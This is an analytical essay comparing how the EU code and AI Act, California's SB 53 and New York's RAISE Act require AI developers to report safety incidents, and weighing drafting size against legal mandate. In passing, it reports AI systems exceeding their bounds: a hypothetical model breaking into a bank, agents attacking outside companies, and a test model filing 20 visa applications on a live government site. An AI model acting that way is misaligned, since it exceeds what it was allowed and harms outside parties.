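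If a company learns on 1 March that its model has broken into a bank's computers, its first report is due by 6 March. The report must cover seven points, including the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If that happens on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June and must include a root cause analysis.

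Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first report would be due by 16 March, if the break-in counted as a critical safety incident at all. The report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

New York uses the same four items but sets a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't gain time by putting off its own conclusion. California's 15 days start with "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when that happened.

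The EU code's full score depends on the EU AI Act. Article 55 of the Act obliges providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission can fine them for breaching that duty. Without the Act, the code would score four, because it would lose the points for an outside check and a sanction. The Act's own duty also scores about four. It has an addressee, a mandatory verb, a regulator and a fine, but it doesn't set a number of days or list what to report, and most of the precision came from the code's 13 drafters.

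### Equal scores, unequal coverage

The three firm duties would have applied differently to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The EU code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that a signatory must report within five days. California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the attack did not require a report under SB 53. New York's law does not apply until January 2027, but it copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it might not require a report of an attack like this one either.

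Even in the EU, the answer is disputed. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required OpenAI's report. The dispute is partly about whether the Act covers a model still in testing. A company that signs the code agrees to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act.

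SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident in two ways. The whistleblower chapter counts the theft of a model's weights if it leads to death, injury or damage to property, but the reporting chapter counts it only if it leads to death or injury. The wider definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, so it creates no extra duty to report. The mismatch may be left over from the late amendments, and it suggests that a small drafting team can still produce an inconsistent text.

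Companies may fail to report even where the score is high, and may report where it is low. The Commission says OpenAI failed to submit a required report about its models' contact with RubyGems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic went to the US government on its own initiative after a model under test found a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt.

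### Sorting the documents by size and legal mandate

The next table sorts the eight texts into four groups. The first results column counts everyone who commented on, voted on or signed the text, with more than 40 classed as large. The second counts only drafters, with more than 20 classed as large. Nobody has published how many people drafted the Hiroshima, Seoul and Paris texts, but it was probably a small number of officials and company staff.

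| Group | Counting everyone | Counting drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with a legal mandate | EU code (6), SB 53 (6), RAISE Act (6) | None |
| Large, without one | OECD (0), UNESCO (0) | OECD (0), UNESCO (0) |
| Small, with a legal mandate | None | EU code (6), SB 53 (6), RAISE Act (6) |
| Small, without one | Hiroshima (1), Seoul (0), Paris (1) | Hiroshima (1), Seoul (0), Paris (1) |

The apparent effect of a body's size reverses depending on who is counted. Large bodies average 3.6 points and small ones 0.7 when everyone involved is counted, but large bodies average zero and small ones 3.3 when only drafters are. Texts with a legal mandate average six points and texts without one average 0.4, regardless of how size is counted.

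The cut-off for the number of drafters is also somewhat arbitrary. It falls between the EU code's 13 experts and the 24 who wrote UNESCO's first draft, and having 11 more people is unlikely to explain a six-point difference.

Small groups without a mandate did hardly better than large ones, which suggests that size was not the main obstacle. Neither the seven G7 governments nor the 16 Seoul companies set a deadline for reporting incidents. The Seoul companies were able to agree on deadlines, since they accepted one for publishing their safety frameworks.

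### Is the result built into the scoring?

Two of the six questions are about an outside check and a sanction. A text can hardly have these without a law behind it, so a legal mandate raises the score almost by definition.

Leaving out those two questions gives a fairer test. The three texts with a mandate then score four out of four, and none of the others scores more than one. Without the question about verbs, the three remaining questions are all about precision. The texts with a mandate score three out of three on these, and the others still score no more than one. So the texts with a mandate are more precise as well as more enforceable, and the definitions don't guarantee that they would be more precise.

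The scores also depend on which duty is compared. For publishing a safety framework, the Seoul commitments would score four instead of zero, close to SB 53, so a promise can be precise without a legal mandate. A mandate may matter more for incident reports because they are less welcome to companies. A developer filing one has to tell a regulator that something went wrong, rather than describe its precautions in its own words as it would in a framework.

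The documents' dates may also explain some of the differences, but not all of them. The OECD and UNESCO adopted their texts in 2019 and 2021, when far fewer people were discussing accidents with advanced models, and all three texts with full marks date from 2025. But the Paris declaration is the newest of the eight and scores only one, even though its signatories had just seen several AI agents attack outside companies.

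### Eight texts are too few

The three texts with a legal mandate received the three top scores. If those scores had fallen at random among the eight texts, the chance of this result would be 1 in 56, or about 2 per cent. This calculation assumes that the texts are independent of one another, which they are not, so the low probability is weaker evidence than it appears.

New York's reporting duty largely copies California's. The four kinds of critical safety incident in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match those in SB 53 almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final compromise replaced much of the text with language similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' duties on safety frameworks identical. They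 are nearly so, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe their approach.

If the two state laws are counted as one, there are seven texts and two top scores, and the chance rises to 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Adding more states would not help much. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects of the Illinois law as well, but if Illinois also borrowed from California, its law is not independent evidence.

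Social scientists call this Galton's problem. In 1889 the English scientist Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies because some of them might have copied their customs from one another. Counting societies that did so as independent cases exaggerates the evidence.

Statutes also copy from soft law. SB 53 defines an AI model in nearly the OECD's words, as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and New York adopted the same definition. In draft guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) said it wanted to align where possible with the OECD's incident reporting framework, which the OECD developed separately from its 2019 recommendation. A body whose own text scores zero can therefore still influence a binding text, but a table that scores each text separately doesn't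 show this.

California's SB 53 could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable without any change to the guidance's text. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during AI training. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least about as strict. A developer that chose to follow an accepted document and then failed to meet its standards would violate SB 53. It is unclear whether the October document is strict enough to qualify, and California does not appear to have accepted any federal document so far.

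### When governments choose the forum to suit the result

A more serious problem is that governments choose where to send an issue. They can go to a legislature or set up a process under an existing law if they want a binding rule, but a large international forum is convenient if they want to show concern without committing themselves. The weak text and the size of the forum would then both result from what the governments wanted.

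An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose governments start 100 AI projects and seriously want a binding rule in 30 of them. They give 24 of those 30 to small teams and six to large forums, and they give 20 of the other 70 to small teams and 50 to large forums. Suppose also that size has no effect, and that every serious project produces a binding rule while none of the others does.

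| | Small teams | Large forums |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 44 | 56 |
| Firm rules | 24 | 6 |
| Success rate | 55% | 11% |

Small teams appear to be five times as successful, although moving a project from one kind of body to the other would change nothing.

The real cases partly fit this account. The General Assembly never asked the UN's Global Dialogue to write rules, and the EU's 52 experts wrote firmer recommendations once the Commission asked them for advice on policy instead of ethics. The Council of Europe fits less well, because its members wanted a binding treaty but loosened it to win the United States' signature.

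The same objection applies to the legal mandate. Legislators attach fines to a duty when they want companies to obey it, and they may set a deadline for the same reason. If so, the mandate and the precision have a common cause, and adding a mandate to the Paris declaration would not by itself have produced a five-day deadline.

The companies that signed both the EU code and the Paris declaration provide a better test, because their own preferences are less likely to explain the difference between the documents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral accepted the code's reporting deadlines in 2025. In November 2026, in a much smaller group, they accepted only a sentence in the declaration about the value of sharing information. The most obvious difference is that only the code was backed by a law.

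The number of participants is unlikely to explain the weaker Paris text, since far more people took part in the code. But this comparison is also imperfect, because the four companies may have seen no point in repeating a duty they already had, and nine governments also had to accept the Paris wording. Some of those governments have no AI law of their own and may have been the ones reluctant to accept a stronger text.

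### Studies of many documents at once

Larger collections of documents could in principle overcome the shortage of cases. Researchers have compiled several, mostly to find out which values the documents share.

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. It recorded how many of 25 ethical topics each document covered and how deeply. Documents from governments and NGOs covered more topics than those from companies, engaged more with law and regulation, and came from more participatory processes.

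This is the closest any of these studies comes to addressing size, and it doesn't support the idea that participation makes a text vaguer. But the study compared sectors, so it can't separate the effect of participation from other differences between a ministry and a company. Participation is also not the same as the number of participants. And covering more topics does not make a document more binding. If each new participant adds a favourite topic, the list will grow even if nobody accepts a duty.

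*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations and identified 17 recurring principles. It also recorded each document's legal force, and nearly all were non-binding. This confirms that the soft texts described earlier are typical, but it leaves hardly any binding documents to compare them with. The choice of sample partly explains this shortage, because researchers who look for guidelines will mostly find non-binding texts. The review did not test whether the size of the drafting body made a difference.

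The most recent study, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), analysed 13 documents from the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe, published between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, and software that groups related words searched all 13 for topics. Together, the two methods produced 157 concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes describing what these bodies expect of successful AI.

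The hand coding allows a rough comparison with the bodies described earlier.

| Document | Concepts found by hand |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 59 |
| EU expert group's guidelines | 51 |
| UNESCO recommendation | 49 |
| G20 ministerial statement | 45 |
| OECD recommendation | 39 |
| Council of Europe treaty | 30 |

The AI Act and the treaty, the two texts designed to be binding, are at opposite ends of the list, so the number of concepts in a text is a poor guide to its legal force. The number doesn't track membership either, since the texts from UNESCO's 193 states and the EU's 52 experts differ by only two concepts. Length probably explains more, because the AI Act is far longer than the treaty.

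Golpayegani and colleagues found that the earlier EU documents dealt mainly with ethical principles, and the later ones with compliance, risk classification and enforcement. They call this change a "regulatory turn". It fits the pattern in the incident duties, but eight of the 13 documents came from the EU, and the AI Act was the only regulation among them. The finding therefore describes how one legislature moved from principles to law. The researchers also did not record how many people wrote or commented on each text.

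Counting topics also doesn't show how binding a commitment is. Golpayegani and colleagues list "incident reporting" as a concept, and a topic count could find it in both the Paris declaration and SB 53. But the Paris signatories only recognised its value, while California set a deadline and a fine. Golpayegani and colleagues themselves warn that international bodies often use the same terms for different commitments.

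Reviews of the wider literature have the same gap. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) summarised nine earlier reviews and found that few described governance mechanisms an organisation could put into practice. It covers the frameworks, principles, practices and stakeholder roles the reviews discussed, but not how many people had drafted the frameworks.

To test the effect of a body's size, researchers would need to score the same duty in every text and record how many drafters, commenters and veto holders each text had, along with its date, its legal mandate and any earlier text it copied. Much of this information is missing even for the best-known documents. Of the eight compared here, only the EU code and UNESCO's first draft have an exact published number of drafters.
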